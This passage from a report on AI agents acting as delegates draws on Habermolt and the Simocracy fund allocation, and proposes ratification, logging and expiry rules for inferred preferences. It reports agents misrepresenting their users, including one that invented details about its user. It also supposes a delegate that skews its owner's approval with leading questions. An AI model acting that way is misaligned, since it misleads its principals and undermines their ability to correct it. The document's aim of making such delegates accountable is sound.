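A delegate may still need to ask questions even if its principal can correct it afterwards. Experience with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in debates on behalf of their users, suggests that people seldom make such corrections. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABERMOLT* that each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It can then join debates, write an opinion and rank proposed statements while the user is away. Users can edit any of this at any time, and the site then recalculates the group's position.

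The site also emails each user every week. Another AI model looks for the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented the user, and the email links to a page where the user can change it. Even so, only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one.

This could mean that the other 83 were satisfied, but some evidence suggests that the agents did not represent them closely. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison with interviews is limited because only 33 opinions followed one, and people who agree to an interview may hold more unusual views.

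Low and colleagues point out that when a user of the site makes a correction, it doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. They suggest asking the user. If the owner's delegate had misunderstood the owner from the start, it should review every award based on that misunderstanding. If the owner has changed their mind, the earlier awards were right when the delegate made them, and only future ones should change.

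Corrections in Habermolt usually reached the agent's memory and affected its later opinions, but they did not change opinions it had already given in other debates. Users had to find and edit those themselves, which would be more work the more an agent had done for them. Low and colleagues recommend dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each one to the contributions it influenced. Then an owner who deleted "prefers roofers he knows" would see a list of the contracts that depended on it.

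### Spending money without ratification

On Habermolt, a mistaken opinion could stand until someone noticed it, but money spent by mistake is harder to recover. In June 2026 the Cosmos Institute and Edge City, which organises temporary communities, gave personal AI agents to people attending a month-long gathering in California. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) describes how some attendees used a system called Simocracy to create AI personas, or Sims, to help spend a community fund. Each Sim could have its own principles, values and way of speaking.

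There were 82 Sims and 35 proposals, including a sauna, filament for 3D printers and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim explained its view of the proposals and estimated how much extra value each would bring at different levels of funding. A program then combined the estimates and allocated $1,000. The system recorded decisions on how to allocate $10,000 in total, but the people whose Sims took part had not confirmed the final allocation.

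One person said their Sim had voted much as they would have. Another enjoyed their Sim's snarky personality but corrected one of its votes. These are only two comments, and the organisers did not measure how often Sims agreed with their owners. A persona can also be convincing but wrong. One early user of the personal agents discovered that the agent had invented details about them.

The people had helped to write their Sims' principles, so they had authorised something in advance. The agents in Project Deal, run by Anthropic, also closed deals without human intervention, but they had prices to work from. An agent with a price limit knows exactly when to stop, but it can't tell from a principle such as "support science" whether a study of trauma imaging should get $200 or $2,000. An agent therefore has more reason to ask for approval of the result when its advance instructions are less precise.

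Kosters and colleagues conclude that such systems need ratification, along with ways to correct a decision, withdraw from the process and appeal. But ratifying every round could have been wasteful. If each of the 82 people had spent $20 worth of time on it, approving one $1,000 round would have cost $1,640. Ratifying the complete $10,000 allocation once, with the same effort, would have been easier to justify. Letting the allocation stand unless somebody objected would have cost even less, but Habermolt's experience is a reason not to treat silence as approval.

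In the village, which had 239 agents, around twenty people wrote explicit policies for how their agents should negotiate with others, although nobody had suggested it. They were a small minority, much like the users who revised their opinions on Habermolt. A delegate should make it easy for its owner to write such a policy, but its safety cannot depend on the owner doing so.

### What to log and report

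The delegate needs a log that would let the owner reconstruct an award later. For each tender it should record:

- both bids as they stood at the time, and the version of the instruction in force
- the score each bid received, and the scale used
- which bidder the record predicted, and whether that prediction affected the award
- the exact wording and order of any question, and the owner's answer
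- whether the owner or the delegate made the choice
- how the job turned out

The delegate has to record how it worded the question, because an answer to a leading question is weaker evidence than an answer to a fair one, and a file that says only "owner approved" doesn't show which kind was asked. It also has to note when it gave its own opinion first. Otherwise an award that the owner accepted on the delegate's advice could later count as proof that the owner wanted it.

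Nobody will read the whole log, so the reports should be much shorter. The delegate should raise a conflict before signing if it is important enough to justify a question. Once a month or so, it can list the small conflicts it did not raise, the gaps it filled from the record, and the total value of the contracts affected. The owner is more likely to react to a sentence such as "I used your past choices to break three ties this month, and all three jobs went to people you know" than to an attachment with 40 awards.

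The best time to ask the owner for a correction is when they are already thinking about the subject. If the delegate is about to use an inferred rule to choose between two bids in a tender, it can show the owner the rule next to the bids, with an option to delete the rule. This should get more attention than a settings page the owner has to remember to visit.

The owner can also decide an occasional tender without seeing the scores or the delegate's preferred bid. Doing this for one tender in five would give only four comparisons in 20 tenders, too few to measure a match rate precisely. But these choices would be free of the delegate's influence, and they would add to the record. If the owner chose differently from the delegate in three of the four, the delegate should ask about the rule.

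### When an inferred rule should lapse

An inferred rule that stays in force until somebody objects may last indefinitely, because few people object. It is safer for the rule to expire unless the principal renews it. How long it should last depends on how quickly the principal's wishes change. If they had a 5% chance of changing each month, as in the illustration from Capponi and colleagues, a one-year rule would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of being out of date by the time it expired.

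Some events should end or suspend a rule sooner:

- The owner gives a new instruction on the same subject.
- The owner makes a choice that the rule says they would not make, and says it was not an exception.
- The reason behind the rule disappears, for example because the roofer who answered the phone on Sundays has retired.
- Someone else takes over the decisions, since one manager's habits are no guide to the next manager's wishes.
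- The developer replaces the underlying model, which may apply the same written rule differently.

The last case calls for rerunning old tenders before the new model awards any contracts. If the new model picks different winners from the same files and instructions, the owner needs to know before the rule takes effect again.

When a rule lapses, the delegate should return to the owner's stated criteria instead of looking for another pattern. It can keep the old tenders as evidence for its next question to the owner. A rule that only breaks ties can reasonably last longer than one the owner approved to override the weights, because an outdated tie-break still selects a bid that scores as well as any other.
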